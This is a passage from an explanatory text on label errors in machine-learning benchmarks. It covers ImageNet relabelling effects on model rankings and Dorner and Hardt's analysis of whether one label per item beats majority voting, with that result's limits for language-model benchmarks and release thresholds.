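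The best model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be chance. Its answers were re-marked as right on 26% of the pictures previously marked wrong, and as wrong on 13% of those previously marked right. These changes nearly cancelled because more of its answers had been marked right than wrong. No model in the top ten moved by more than two places, but that is a large shift for someone choosing between the first and third models. Across all 103 models, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two rankings was 0.93, which means that about 3.5% of all pairs of models changed order. Most pairs were never in doubt, because the 103 include both weak and strong models.

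A benchmark builder can also get a difficult test with sound labels by selecting images that models often misclassify and then checking their labels. Guo started from 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had misclassified and kept the 444 for which both relabellings of ImageNet gave the original label and no other. Models not used in the selection scored 22% on the full 5,735 and 44% on the 444, so the smaller set was still hard.

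### More items or better labels

A fixed labeling budget can pay for several labels per item, combined by majority vote, or for one label each on more items. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that for comparing two models on items with two possible labels, one label each on more items gives a better chance of identifying the better model if the budget is large enough.

If three workers label each item and each is right with probability q, independently of the others, taking the majority vote raises the expected gap between the models by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Using the same number of labels on three times as many items, with one label each, reduces the standard error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which is always the larger gain.

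The table applies this to the models with true accuracies of 95% and 93%, and to workers who are right 90% of the time. The last row adds perfect labels for comparison.

| Labels | Items | Labels that are right | Expected gap | Chance that the better model scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker per item | 3,000 | 90% | 1.6 points | 99.5% |
| Majority of three workers | 1,000 | 97.2% | 1.9 points | 96% |
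| Perfect labels | 1,000 | 100% | 2.0 points | 97% |

Three thousand mediocre labels are better for comparing models than a thousand perfect ones. If a perfect label costs more than 1.56 times as much as one that is right 90% of the time, it is better to buy the cheaper labels, because 1.56 is the factor given earlier for labels of that accuracy.

Dorner and Hardt's proof covers only large budgets, but they also calculated the exact probabilities for billions of combinations of accuracy, gap and budget, and one label per item was the better choice in every case. The result still depends on several conditions that benchmarks for language models often fail to meet.

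Labelling more items once each is the better choice only if unlabelled items are cheap. Comments and photographs are, but a question for Humanity's Last Exam takes a specialist's time to write. With workers who are right 90% of the time, three labels per item become the better choice once an unlabelled item costs more than about four times as much as a label.

The labels must also not favour the worse model. Dorner and Hardt assume that labels are at least as accurate on the items that only the better model gets right as on the items that only the worse model gets right. This assumption is plausible if the items that the better model gets wrong are also hard for people. It fails if the worse model has trained on the test set or has learned the labellers' habits.

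Suppose labels are correct for 75% of the items that only the better model gets right and 90% of the items that only the worse model gets right. If the models' errors are independent, as before, the better model's expected lead is 0.5 × 6.65 − 0.8 × 4.65, or about −0.4 points. The worse model scores higher, and a larger test makes that result more certain. Taking the majority of three independent labels per item would change the lead to +0.2 points and restore the correct order, but voting does not help if the workers share a misconception.

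Dorner and Hardt define the right answer as the one that most of the worker population would give, so their theorem doesn't cover questions on which most workers are wrong and an expert is right. It also doesn't cover tests with more than two labels, for which the problem is still open.

Their last exception concerns people who need a model's actual accuracy and not just its rank. OpenAI uses benchmark results in decisions about whether a model is safe to release, and such a decision may depend on whether a score passes a threshold. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time scores about 86%, whether the benchmark has a thousand items or a million. Correcting that score requires better labels, or a reliable estimate of how often, and on which items, the existing ones are wrong.
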